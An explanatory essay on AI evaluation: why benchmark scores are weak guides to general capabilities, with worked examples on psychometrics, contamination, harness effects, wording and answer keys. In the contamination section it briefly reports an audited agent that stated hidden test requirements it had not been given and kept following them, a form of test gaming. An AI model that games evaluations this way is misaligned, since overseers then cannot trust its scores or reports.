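# From task results to general capabilities: why the step is hard in AI evaluation

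## What a task result says and what a capability claim adds

AI evaluation means observing how AI systems behave in order to compare them, improve them or decide what to use them for. Most evaluations are tests in which researchers give a system a set of problems, score its answers and publish the result. Developers then quote the result as a sign of progress, companies use it to choose a product, and governments treat it as evidence of what malicious users might do with the system. Most of these readers want to know how the system will do on their own problems rather than on the test problems. For that they need a claim about what the system can do in general, which researchers call a claim about its capabilities.

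A *task* is a kind of problem that someone asks a system to solve, such as translating a sentence or fixing a bug. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions. An *item*, which many papers call an "instance", is one concrete problem within a task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. *AI Watch Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, 2020), a technical report for the European Commission, adds that the tasks in a benchmark should be representative of their domain. The report puts "representative" in brackets, but much of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

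Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the relation between these things down formally. A task M generates items μ, and a handful of parameters fixes each item: for a maze, its width, its height, the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. A distribution p gives the frequency of each item. A system π produces a response on an item, which may differ from one attempt to the next, and its *performance* ψ(π, μ) is the expected value of that response. If a solved maze counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, ψ is simply the success rate on that maze. The *score* on a benchmark is then an average:

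score(π) = Σ p(μ) · ψ(π, μ), summed over the items.

This number depends on both the system and the choice of items. If the large mazes are replaced with small ones, the score rises even though the system is the same. A *capability*, or ability, is a property of the system that explains its success across many tasks and predicts its success on new ones. Unlike the score, it is not supposed to depend on the choice of items. Nobody can observe it directly, so evaluators have to infer it from results.

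### Two ways to evaluate a system

Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), an early version of a 2017 journal article, separates task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Most evaluation in the field is task-oriented: human judges try to tell a machine from a person, systems work through a benchmark, or systems play against each other. Ability-oriented evaluation describes a system by its cognitive abilities rather than by the tasks its makers designed it to solve. Burden calls the two kinds performance-oriented and capability-oriented evaluation.

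A performance-oriented evaluator reports the percentage of mazes that a system solved. A capability-oriented evaluator might report the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve, or separate levels for handling obstacles and for exploring efficiently. Burden objects that the percentage means little unless one knows how hard the mazes were. A system that solves 80 percent is probably better than one that solves 50 percent, but both may be poor if the mazes were trivial. Two systems that each solve 99 percent may also differ considerably on mazes the test left out.

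*Just aware enough* (2026) reports Hernández-Orallo's view that specialised systems should be evaluated on tasks and general ones on abilities. Someone who buys a program to read number plates should test it on number plates. A language model has no such list of jobs, because its users can combine tasks at will (Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin). The number of test items needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of dimensions on which they vary. Six dimensions with ten settings each already require a million items.

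Ability-oriented evaluation takes more work because the evaluator needs a theory of what makes an item difficult and of how difficulty and ability together produce a result. Tests made for people do not supply such a theory. Hernández-Orallo points out in a conference abstract that some programs not regarded as intelligent have done reasonably well on IQ tests.

### Ten questions and two systems

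Suppose a test has ten questions that rise in difficulty from 1 to 10, and two systems take it once each. A score of 1 marks a correct answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B both score 60 percent, with six questions solved and four failed. Pairing each solved question with each failed one gives 24 pairs. The solved question is the easier of the two in all 24 pairs for A and in 12 for B, which is the number we would expect if B's success were unrelated to difficulty.

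A's results therefore support the claim that A can handle questions of this kind up to a difficulty of about 6. We can test this claim on new questions, since A should solve one of difficulty 3 and fail one of difficulty 9. The claim also holds when the test gets easier or harder. A scores 100 percent on the five easier questions and 20 percent on the five harder ones, and a level of about 6 explains both scores. B scores 60 percent on each half. Its results support, at most, the claim that it might solve about 60 percent of further questions from the same pool. Even that estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten questions, which give a 95 percent interval of about 31 to 83 percent.

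In 1927, the psychologist Edward Thorndike used the terms "area" and "altitude" for these quantities. *From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) quotes the passage at the start of the chapter. Area is the total number of tasks a person gets right, and altitude is the difficulty at which the person reaches a given success rate. A and B have the same area, but only A has an altitude that we can read from the results.

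The example assumes that the questions have a known order of difficulty. That order has to come from somewhere other than A's own answers, or the argument is circular. It also has to reflect what is difficult for machines, which may differ from what is difficult for people. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a counting task on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell sharply when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 instead of a common one such as 100. A human examiner probably wouldn't have ranked the questions that way. B's scattered results might look orderly under another ranking. They might also come from two separate abilities, for instance if the six questions B solved were all algebra and the four it failed were all geometry. B's results therefore don't support a claim of stable capability on this scale,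 but they don't prove that B lacks one.

One attempt per question is also weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unstable output or a program that misread the answer. It infers capability from consistent behaviour across groups of similar items. A ten-item example in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows why repeated attempts matter too. One model solves six items on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine items on some of its four attempts but none of them on all four. If the second model succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts, both have a pass rate of 60 percent, even though the second can solve more of the items and solves none of them reliably.

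Whether the second model "has the capability" then depends on a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of success. The lower one is close to zero, and below it a correct answer practically never occurs. Above the higher one, δ, the model counts as capable and a lucky guess no longer explains its success. The choice of δ has to depend on the purpose. A programmer who checks every suggestion can accept a low δ, while for a dangerous capability a single success may be enough to worry about.

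### From task A to task B

In *Tracking AI*, a short paper for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez called for moving from tasks to capabilities. They argued that when someone solves a task, other researchers struggle to tell whether the success would survive even small changes in the data, the domain knowledge, the settings, the team or the computing power. People want to infer whether a good result on task A means a similarly good result on task B. To answer this question, they took the notion of capability from psychology, treating a capability as whatever justifies extrapolating from A to B. They added that AI research lacked both the tools and the data to use the notion as psychologists do.

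The step from task results to capabilities was meant to serve two purposes, integration and evaluation. Integration here means pooling results. If one system has a score on a translation test and another has a score on a maze test, the two scores share no items and no unit, so their average is meaningless. But if both scores depend on the same underlying capability, each is evidence about that capability, and they can be analysed together. In their report for the Commission, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explicitly call for combining results from many systems on related tasks into abilities. The conference paper's footnote on "integration" is slightly confusing because it links to a US research roadmap about building integrated systems, which is a different matter.

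A capability claim is useful in evaluation because it can cover tasks that nobody has tested. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports a small experiment on whether such claims do this. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on Amazon reviews, with a different random seed each time. This produced 100 classifiers of positive and negative reviews with about the same accuracy on that material. They then tested all 100 on eight narrower capabilities within sentiment analysis and fitted a linear model to see what predicted accuracy on reviews from other domains. Results on the capability tests were a strong signal. Classifiers that performed about equally well on the original task thus differed in ways that affected their accuracy in other domains, and the capability tests detected those differences. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because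 the 100 systems share one architecture and one job, and the researchers took the eight capabilities from an earlier study instead of discovering them in the data.

*Tracking AI* lists eight reasons why capabilities are so hard to determine. Three of them bear directly on the inference from A to B:

- Researchers have no criteria for how specific or general a system is, and often do not disclose the resources behind a result. A system that succeeded through huge amounts of task-specific data may have little to carry over.
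- Training and testing have become hard to keep apart, for instance when a system learns by playing against itself or trains in the environment that later serves as the test.
- The field has no taxonomy that maps benchmarks to the capabilities they call on.

The other five are confusion about what it means to reproduce a result, the narrowing of research to a few dominant methods, too little comparison with natural intelligence, too little data on how AI progress matches the needs of the labour market, and poor understanding of when a research advance becomes a usable service. These concern how capability estimates are used, or the health of the field, more than the estimates themselves.

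The proposed remedy was the AIcollaboratory, an open database being built for AI Watch, the European Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe. It recorded each result by system (who), task (what) and testing method (how). For example, an entry might record that DQN, a game-playing program, scored 5,184 on the Atari game Beam Rider under a certain procedure. Systems belonged to families and tasks to clusters, and users could regroup both, on the view that no single hierarchy of abilities is the true one. Contributors could also record that a task requires some ability, for example that a certain pronoun puzzle requires common sense, with a weight between 0 and 1 and a reference to the literature. The design treated capabilities as latent variables, an idea from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. Latent variables are quantities inferred from a pattern of results,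 and in this design they connect systems to tasks.

On November 25, 2019, the database held 1,800 systems, 581 tasks and 6,720 results, most of them from public collections such as Papers with Code and OpenML. A full grid of systems by tasks would have more than a million cells, so at least 99 percent of it was empty. The average system had fewer than four results. These gaps are a good argument for using capabilities to estimate the missing results, but four results are very little evidence from which to infer a capability.

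The project seems to have lapsed. The authors had said that many such initiatives lose momentum and close, and had counted on the Commission's backing to keep theirs going. According to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, last updated in May 2026, AI Watch ran from 2018 to 2022 and a Scientific AI Hub then replaced it. The page lists reports and dashboards among the results but does not mention the AIcollaboratory. The Commission's undated *AI Collaboratory* page still describes the database as "being created".

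### What it means to have a capability

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* found no agreed definition in 2024 of what it means for a system to have a capability. It says that most researchers implicitly take a model to have a capability if it does well on tasks that seem to require it, and that they argue informally about cases where a model does well on one set of such tasks and badly on another.

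The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes an exam by cheating, or knows the material but panics and fails. Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers look hard for cases where a system succeeds without competence but neglect cases where a competent system fails.

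An earlier study found that people handled the grammar of sentences with deeply nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The first comparison had therefore measured familiarity with the task as well as grammar.

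Competence is defined by "ideal conditions", so a determined defender can blame any failure on conditions that fell short. For example, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on letter-string analogies. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and Webb's group replied that the shuffled version tests counting, which is a separate skill. This leaves open whether counting is a nuisance here or part of the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the failure arises in the same parts of the system that produce its successes. That is a sensible criterion, but applying it requires looking inside the model, so scores alone are not enough.

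Experiments can create some of the ideal conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, measures success on a task three times: with no help, with correct results from the preceding steps, and with false ones. If a model fails to compare two bars in a chart but succeeds once it is given their heights, its weakness is in reading the chart. The method covers only the prerequisites that the researchers thought to declare.

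The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have given the most explicit account of what a capability claim means for a machine, and Burden regards his own notion of capability as broadly the same. They say that a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions (such as a certain prompt and settings for generating text), it reliably does X whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. Loosely, the model would succeed if it tried. "Trying" here means that describing the output as directed at X explains it better than any rival description, which doesn't assume that the model has a mind.

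An evaluator can test whether a correct answer reflects a capability by varying the question and checking whether the answer changes only when it should. Suppose someone instructs a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model added the numbers. If the model were adding, its answer would change when 23 became 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaced the plus sign. The answer stays at 57 both times, so repeating the number in the instruction explains it better. An evaluator using this test runs many items, discards the outputs that fail it, and counts successes among the rest.

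The account deals well with two familiar problems. A model that has memorised a benchmark gives correct answers without attempting the task, and the test should expose this on fresh items. Conversely, a model that refuses requests can score below its ability. Suppose it declines 70 of 100 requests and succeeds on 27 of the other 30. Its score is 27 percent, but its success rate when it tries is 90 percent. An ordinary benchmark score cannot distinguish inability from a failure to attempt the task. In a small exploratory check in *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three language models produced supernatural solutions to problems in 80 to 87 percent of trials when asked for them outright, though such solutions did not appear in their ordinary stories and answers.

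There are objections, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. The 30 requests that the model attempted may have been the easy ones, in which case 90 percent overstates its ability. For some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input changes the right answer, so half of the test can't be applied. A harder case is a model that training has made incapable of attempting X, whatever the prompt. "It would succeed if it tried" may remain true of this model, yet most people would say that it has lost the ability. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model have some action practically available to it by which it would do X.

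The word "some" in "some background conditions" is the most awkward part for safety purposes. One good prompt can establish that a capability is present, but no number of failed prompts establishes that it is absent, because the next one might work. Regulators often want to know whether a capability is absent.

The conditional account doesn't answer the question in *Tracking AI* either. It explains when success on items of type X shows an ability to do X, and it deliberately confines the test to the kind of inputs that the model will meet in use. It leaves open whether an ability to do X implies anything about Y. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* considers three more rigorous definitions, two of which have a similar limit. One states that a model matches a desired function over a specified domain of inputs, which is precise but covers nothing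 outside that domain. The other identifies a capability with a computation inside the network, but technical problems still hamper the search for such computations.

The third view treats capabilities as latent factors that account for differences among many systems across many tests. It is the only one of the three designed to infer performance on one task from results on another, and most attempts to do this with benchmark data rely on it. Its weakness is that researchers have to name the factors themselves, and the names may not fit what the tests measured. Burden accepts that such a factor is a construct of the evaluator, as gravity is a construct of the physicist. He would judge it mainly by how well an estimate from the tests a system has taken predicts its results on tests it has not taken.

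## What a benchmark score contains besides capability

Turning answers to test questions into a leaderboard percentage takes several steps, and something other than capability can affect the score at each one. Suppose a test has 500 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 300 of them without guessing. The numbers in this example are invented, but each step happens in practice.

| Step | Correct answers | Score |
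|---|---|---|
| The model knows 300 answers | 300 | 60% |
| It guesses on the other 200 and gets a quarter of them right | 350 | 70% |
| 40 of those 200 appeared in its training data with their answers | 380 | 76% |
| It refuses 20 questions whose answers it knows | 360 | 72% |
| The answer key is wrong on 20 others that it knows | 340 | 68% |

Guessing and leaked questions inflate the score relative to the model's capability, while refusals and errors in the answer key lower it. Here these effects partly cancel, and a reader who sees only the 68 percent can't work out the size of each. The wording of the questions and the tools available to the model can move a score in either direction. The choice of questions adds random error.

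### The choice of questions

If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80 percent on 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be between 66 and 94 percent. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. If two models each score about 80 percent on separate sets of 30 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this error, because an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores in the same direction.

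Repeated attempts can make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a model tries each of 30 questions ten times. An evaluator who treats these as 300 independent results gets a standard error of 2.3 points. But if the model gets the same result on every attempt at a question, the extra attempts add no information and the standard error is still 7.3 points. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating attempts at one question as a group. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating such errors, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as unclustered ones.

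None of this helps if the pool itself is unrepresentative.

### Guessing, wording and answer format

A model that knows 60 percent of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores about 70 percent, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. The standard correction estimates the share known as (score − g)/(1 − g), where g is the chance of a lucky guess. Guessing also shrinks a 10-point gap in knowledge between two models to a 7.5-point gap in score. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If a model can rule out two options, it gets about half of its guesses right, and the formula counts this partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer questions.

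The correction can also change what researchers infer about capabilities. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analysed scores from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with and without the correction. The uncorrected scores produced an interpretable set of latent variables, while the corrected scores produced a different set that was harder to interpret.

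Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how rewording questions affects benchmark results. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of 52,935 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, and only one did better. Across the six wordings, models gave at least two different answers to between 15 and 30 percent of the questions. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

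So the original wording seems to raise most models' scores. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the originals in training. As support, they point to a larger effect on older benchmarks, but that trend is not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also be less clear than the originals.

Their results include a case of the answer format hiding ability. Six models scored between 22 and 27 percent on all six benchmarks, with almost identical figures, which is what we would expect if they chose the same option every time. One of the six was Mistral-Nemo-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The version that had been trained to do so averaged 63 percent. The base model was probably far more capable than its score suggests but failed to handle the request to answer with only an option number.

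In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects. They gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings of each problem. One language model wrote the rewordings, another discarded those that changed the answer, and a third graded the results. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4 percent on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its score falls to 38.2 percent if a problem counts as solved only when the model gets every wording right, and rises to 99.2 percent if one correct wording is enough.

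The 38.2 percent sounds worse than it is. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly would get all 20 right on only 36 percent of problems. In the same study, one random rewording changed the verdict on about a fifth of the problems, which is a fairer measure. Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but a model that starts at 93 percent can gain at most 7 points.

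No human checked the rewordings or the grading, so both are also open to doubt. The most damaging rewording, which reduced correct answers by 48.9 percent, splits a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example, Phi-4 replies that it lacks information. The paper shortens the reworded problem and omits the measurements, so readers can't tell whether the version Phi-4 received was missing information.

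*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording to grading programs that accept an answer only in one exact form. When a language model graded the answers instead, the scores of two older models varied across paraphrased prompts with a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 points. Results on many individual problems could still have changed, because gains and losses partly cancel in the average. Using a language model as the judge may also introduce a similar problem, since the judge may be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out.

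### Tools and computing budget

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees, runs its commands and determines when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, under a standard harness and 55.4 percent under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. On the biology tasks of *SpatialBench* (2025), the same model scored 38.4, 48.1 and 61.7 percent under three different harnesses. Under Claude Code, it scored only 3 points higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet, so changing the harness affected the score more than switching between those two models.

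*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller effects when comparing harnesses with the model and tasks held fixed. The pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per solved task differed much more, by a factor of up to 40.

Poor connections between harness and benchmark may explain some of the larger score gaps between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. One of those harnesses scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Whether a harness raises or lowers a score also depends on the model, so we can't correct published scores by subtracting a fixed "harness bonus".

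Better models might make the harness matter less, but the evidence is mixed. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), published results on software repair range from 23.2 to 38.8 percent across harnesses for the older GPT-4o, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses under a lenient pass mark (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73), but not when passing a task required full credit (+0.16).

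Extra computing power raises scores as well. If a model solves a task half the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 87.5 percent of the time, so a harness that could always pick out a successful attempt would raise the score from 50 to 87.5 percent. Whether this overstates the capability depends on the claim. The higher figure is right for a product that always makes three attempts, but it would mislead someone who plans to run the model once. A poor harness makes a model look less able than it is, which matters most when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous capability.

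### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test questions enter a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: developers collect the benchmark's files from the web, collect blog posts that discuss the questions, fine-tune on material that resembles the benchmark, or include the questions deliberately.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much deliberate contamination can raise benchmark scores. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The clean copy averaged 42.5 percent on those benchmarks and the contaminated copy 53.3 percent. Contamination raised the score on one maths competition from 21.7 to 40 percent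 but left the score on another at 77.5. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 percent, higher than the contaminated copy.

Later training can weaken the effect of test set contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found in controlled experiments that fresh data dilutes contamination and that fine-tuning can overwrite memorised problems. A falling score may therefore mean that the model is less contaminated. These experiments used one maths benchmark and models of at most 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

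The evidence for frontier models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Much of it concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model repairs real software and hidden tests check the repair. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official repair or the exact problem details for some of the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that OpenAI has stopped publishing scores on this benchmark, and that Anthropic screens for signs of memorisation and excludes the flagged problems. Outside programming, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions.

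*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated cases lowered the results of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8 percent in relative terms, which would turn a score of 75 into about 66. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the drop reached 55.9 percent. The drop was larger on harder tasks, which is worrying because those tasks are supposed to separate the best systems. The excluded cases may also have differed from the rest in difficulty, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

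The problem may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of an agent that stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23 percent of its attempts. Its predecessor never did so. The agent kept following these requirements even after researchers changed the task to contradict them. The paper also tested four public base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. Some wrote out complete test questions, with options and answers, that were not in the prompt. The paper proposes recomputing each score with every leaked question marked wrong. This gives a useful lower figure, but it will often be too low, because a model may have been able to solve some leaked questions anyway.

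*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes biased overtraining, in which a developer trains a model heavily on the type of task in a benchmark without using its actual questions. Removing leaked questions doesn't address this. The model does improve at that type of task, but its score becomes a worse guide to its performance on other tasks.

### Wrong answer keys and refusals

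A wrong answer key normally lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. As models improve, flawed questions account for a growing share of their remaining failures. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports an audit in which OpenAI attributed 82 of 138 failures (59.4 percent) by its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified to faulty tests. If each of the 82 was a different task, at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks have faulty tests, and without cheating, a system might struggle to score much above 84 percent. A higher score could then be a reason for suspicion, since memorising what the hidden tests require is one way to pass a faulty test.

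Flawed items can also raise a model's score. The same paper cites a manual check which found that, for about a third of successful repairs, the solution appeared in the problem description or the comments below it.

Refusals can hide ability, as in the earlier example where a model declined 70 of 100 requests. On ordinary school and science questions, the effect is probably negligible. When Lunardi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase their questions, it declined 31 times in about 53,000. On tests of dangerous knowledge, where developers train models to refuse, the score may largely reflect that training.

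### Four thousand models on one leaderboard

The experiments so far isolate one influence at a time. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a whole leaderboard reflects capability. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ran six benchmarks under standard conditions. The data cover 4,287 open models, submitted by March 2025, and about 20,700 questions on general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, two kinds of reasoning and following instructions. These models are well behind today's best, and many are modified copies of a few originals, so the numbers may not apply to frontier systems.

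The first part of the study compared six accounts of what lies behind the answers:

- *Independent factors*: each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others.
- *One general factor*: a single ability lies behind every question.
- *Hierarchical*: each benchmark has its own ability, and all of these depend on a general one.
- *Correlated factors*: each benchmark has its own ability, and these may correlate freely.
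- *Bifactor*: each question draws on a general ability and on a separate one specific to its benchmark, with no correlation between them.
- *Correlated bifactor*: the same, except that the benchmark-specific abilities may correlate with one another.

Hardy and colleagues drew random subsets of questions 400 times and fitted the six structures to them. The correlated bifactor model reproduced the correlations between questions best, but it was much worse than the plain bifactor model at predicting answers held back from the fitting. It scored 0.77 and the plain model 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore preferred the plain model. Independent factors, the structure implied by reporting each benchmark separately, also scored 0.95 but reproduced the correlations worst.

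None of the six structures accounted for all the correlations. If a structure has captured the capabilities, then among models of equal capability, success on one question should not predict success on another. Psychometricians call this local independence, and it failed under every structure. Something else links the answers, such as overlapping questions or a shared quirk of format. The grouping of questions into benchmarks explains only part of this link. When the researchers reassigned questions to benchmarks at random, an index of the bifactor model's fit (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.84 to 0.80.

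The second part divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks explain 43 percent. The contributor, defined as the submitting account combined with whether the model was still available, explains 8.6 percent, the model's architecture 4.2 percent, and the type of tuning 1.9 percent. Most of the rest comes from combinations of these factors or is unexplained. Benchmark difficulty is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. Without it, the contributor's share is about 15 percent. Not all of this share is noise, because some contributors have better data and training methods and produce better models.

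The third part examined how scores rise with model size. Reliability here is β²/(β² + v), where β is the average slope and v is the variance of the slope from one setting to another. It is 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw scores, whose slope varies by about as much as its average size. The two figures are not directly comparable, as the paper states in a footnote. The raw-score figure measures stability across architectures, benchmarks, contributors and types of tuning, while the general-factor figure measures stability across random draws of questions. A general factor also has only one slope, so that slope can't vary between benchmarks. Based on the paper's figures, leaving out every component of v that involves the benchmark would raise 0.53 to about 0.70. The general factor probably does follow size more steadily than raw scores do, which is a reason to use latent capabilities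 instead, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 suggests.

Finally, Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by their estimated general ability. The overall order largely held, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90 percent of the models at the very top stayed within the top tenth. But of the top 1 percent, some 43 models, only one stayed in that group. Some reshuffling is expected, because the models at the top of any noisy ranking tend to have been lucky. The new ranking also depends on assumptions. It comes from a regression that also uses size, tuning and contributor, and may pull an unusually good model towards what is typical of its kind.

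### Whether the errors average out

A natural reply is that all this matters for a single benchmark but washes out over many. Suppose each of k benchmarks measures a model's ability with an error of standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average is

σ² · [1/k + (1 − 1/k) · ρ].

With σ = 7 points and ρ = 0, averaging 25 benchmarks reduces the error to 1.4 points. With ρ = 0.3, the error is still 4.0 points, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 3.8.

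Averaging scores across benchmarks tends to cancel errors that are independent from one benchmark to the next. The clearest example is chance in the choice of questions, and most answer-key mistakes are probably independent too. Averaging doesn't remove errors that recur across tests, such as those caused by an ill-suited harness, a habit of refusing, trouble with the answer format, or a developer training on benchmark-like material. Guessing on multiple-choice tests always raises scores, so it doesn't cancel either, but the effect has a known size and can be roughly corrected.

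An appendix to *AI Cartography* shows how questions can come to share an error when the analysis leaves out a trait z that differs between models, such as how well they stick to a required format. If z affects question a with strength b₁ and question b with strength b₂, it adds b₁ · b₂ · Var(z) to the covariance between the two answers, even if the questions come from different benchmarks. The study's variance figures suggest that such shared influences matter. The part of the contributor effect that stays the same across benchmarks accounts for 8.6 percent of the variation, and averaging over benchmarks does not reduce it. The part that differs between benchmarks, which averaging does reduce, accounts for only 3.7 percent.

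The scores alone can't show whether that 8.6 percent is error. A contributor whose models do well on all six benchmarks may have trained them better or trained them for the tests, and both produce the same correlations. A statistical model that uses only the scores can misclassify either one as general ability. To tell them apart, evaluators have to change whatever the benchmarks have in common, for example by writing new questions or using a different harness. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would only make the average more precise.

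## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

Comparing models by their average score over many benchmarks requires every model to have taken all of them, which is rarely the case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. Developers then move on to harder tests, and few people go back to run the old models on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations, even though the paper leaves out every model with three scores or fewer.

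Running every model on every test would be expensive, and many of the new scores would be useless for comparing models. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, though the second was much more capable. Likewise, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

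### Averages and ranks

Even with a complete set of scores, the method of combining them matters. Suppose three models take the same three tests and get these invented results.

| | Maths | Coding | Translation | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 2.33 |
| Model B | 50 | 64 | 73 | 62.3 | 1.67 |
| Model C | 45 | 62 | 74 | 60.3 | 2.00 |

The models rank A, B, C by average score but B, C, A by average rank. A's average score is high because it leads by 40 points in maths, while the ranks show only that it came first once and last twice. Either method may be wrong, because the lead could reflect a large or a small difference in ability. A small difference could produce it if the maths questions are all about equally hard, since a slightly better model might then solve most of them and a slightly worse one only half.

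Adding a test can change the order. If A scores 20 on a fourth test, B 70 and C 65, their average scores become 60, 64.3 and 61.5, and A drops from first to last. Adding a model can't change the other models' average scores, but it can change their average ranks. If three more models take the original three tests and each scores about 80 in maths and 50 on the other two, A beats them on every test and keeps its average rank of 2.33. In maths, however, the new models rank between A and B, which worsens B's average rank to 2.67 and C's to 3.00. A is now ahead of both, although the scores of A, B and C haven't changed.

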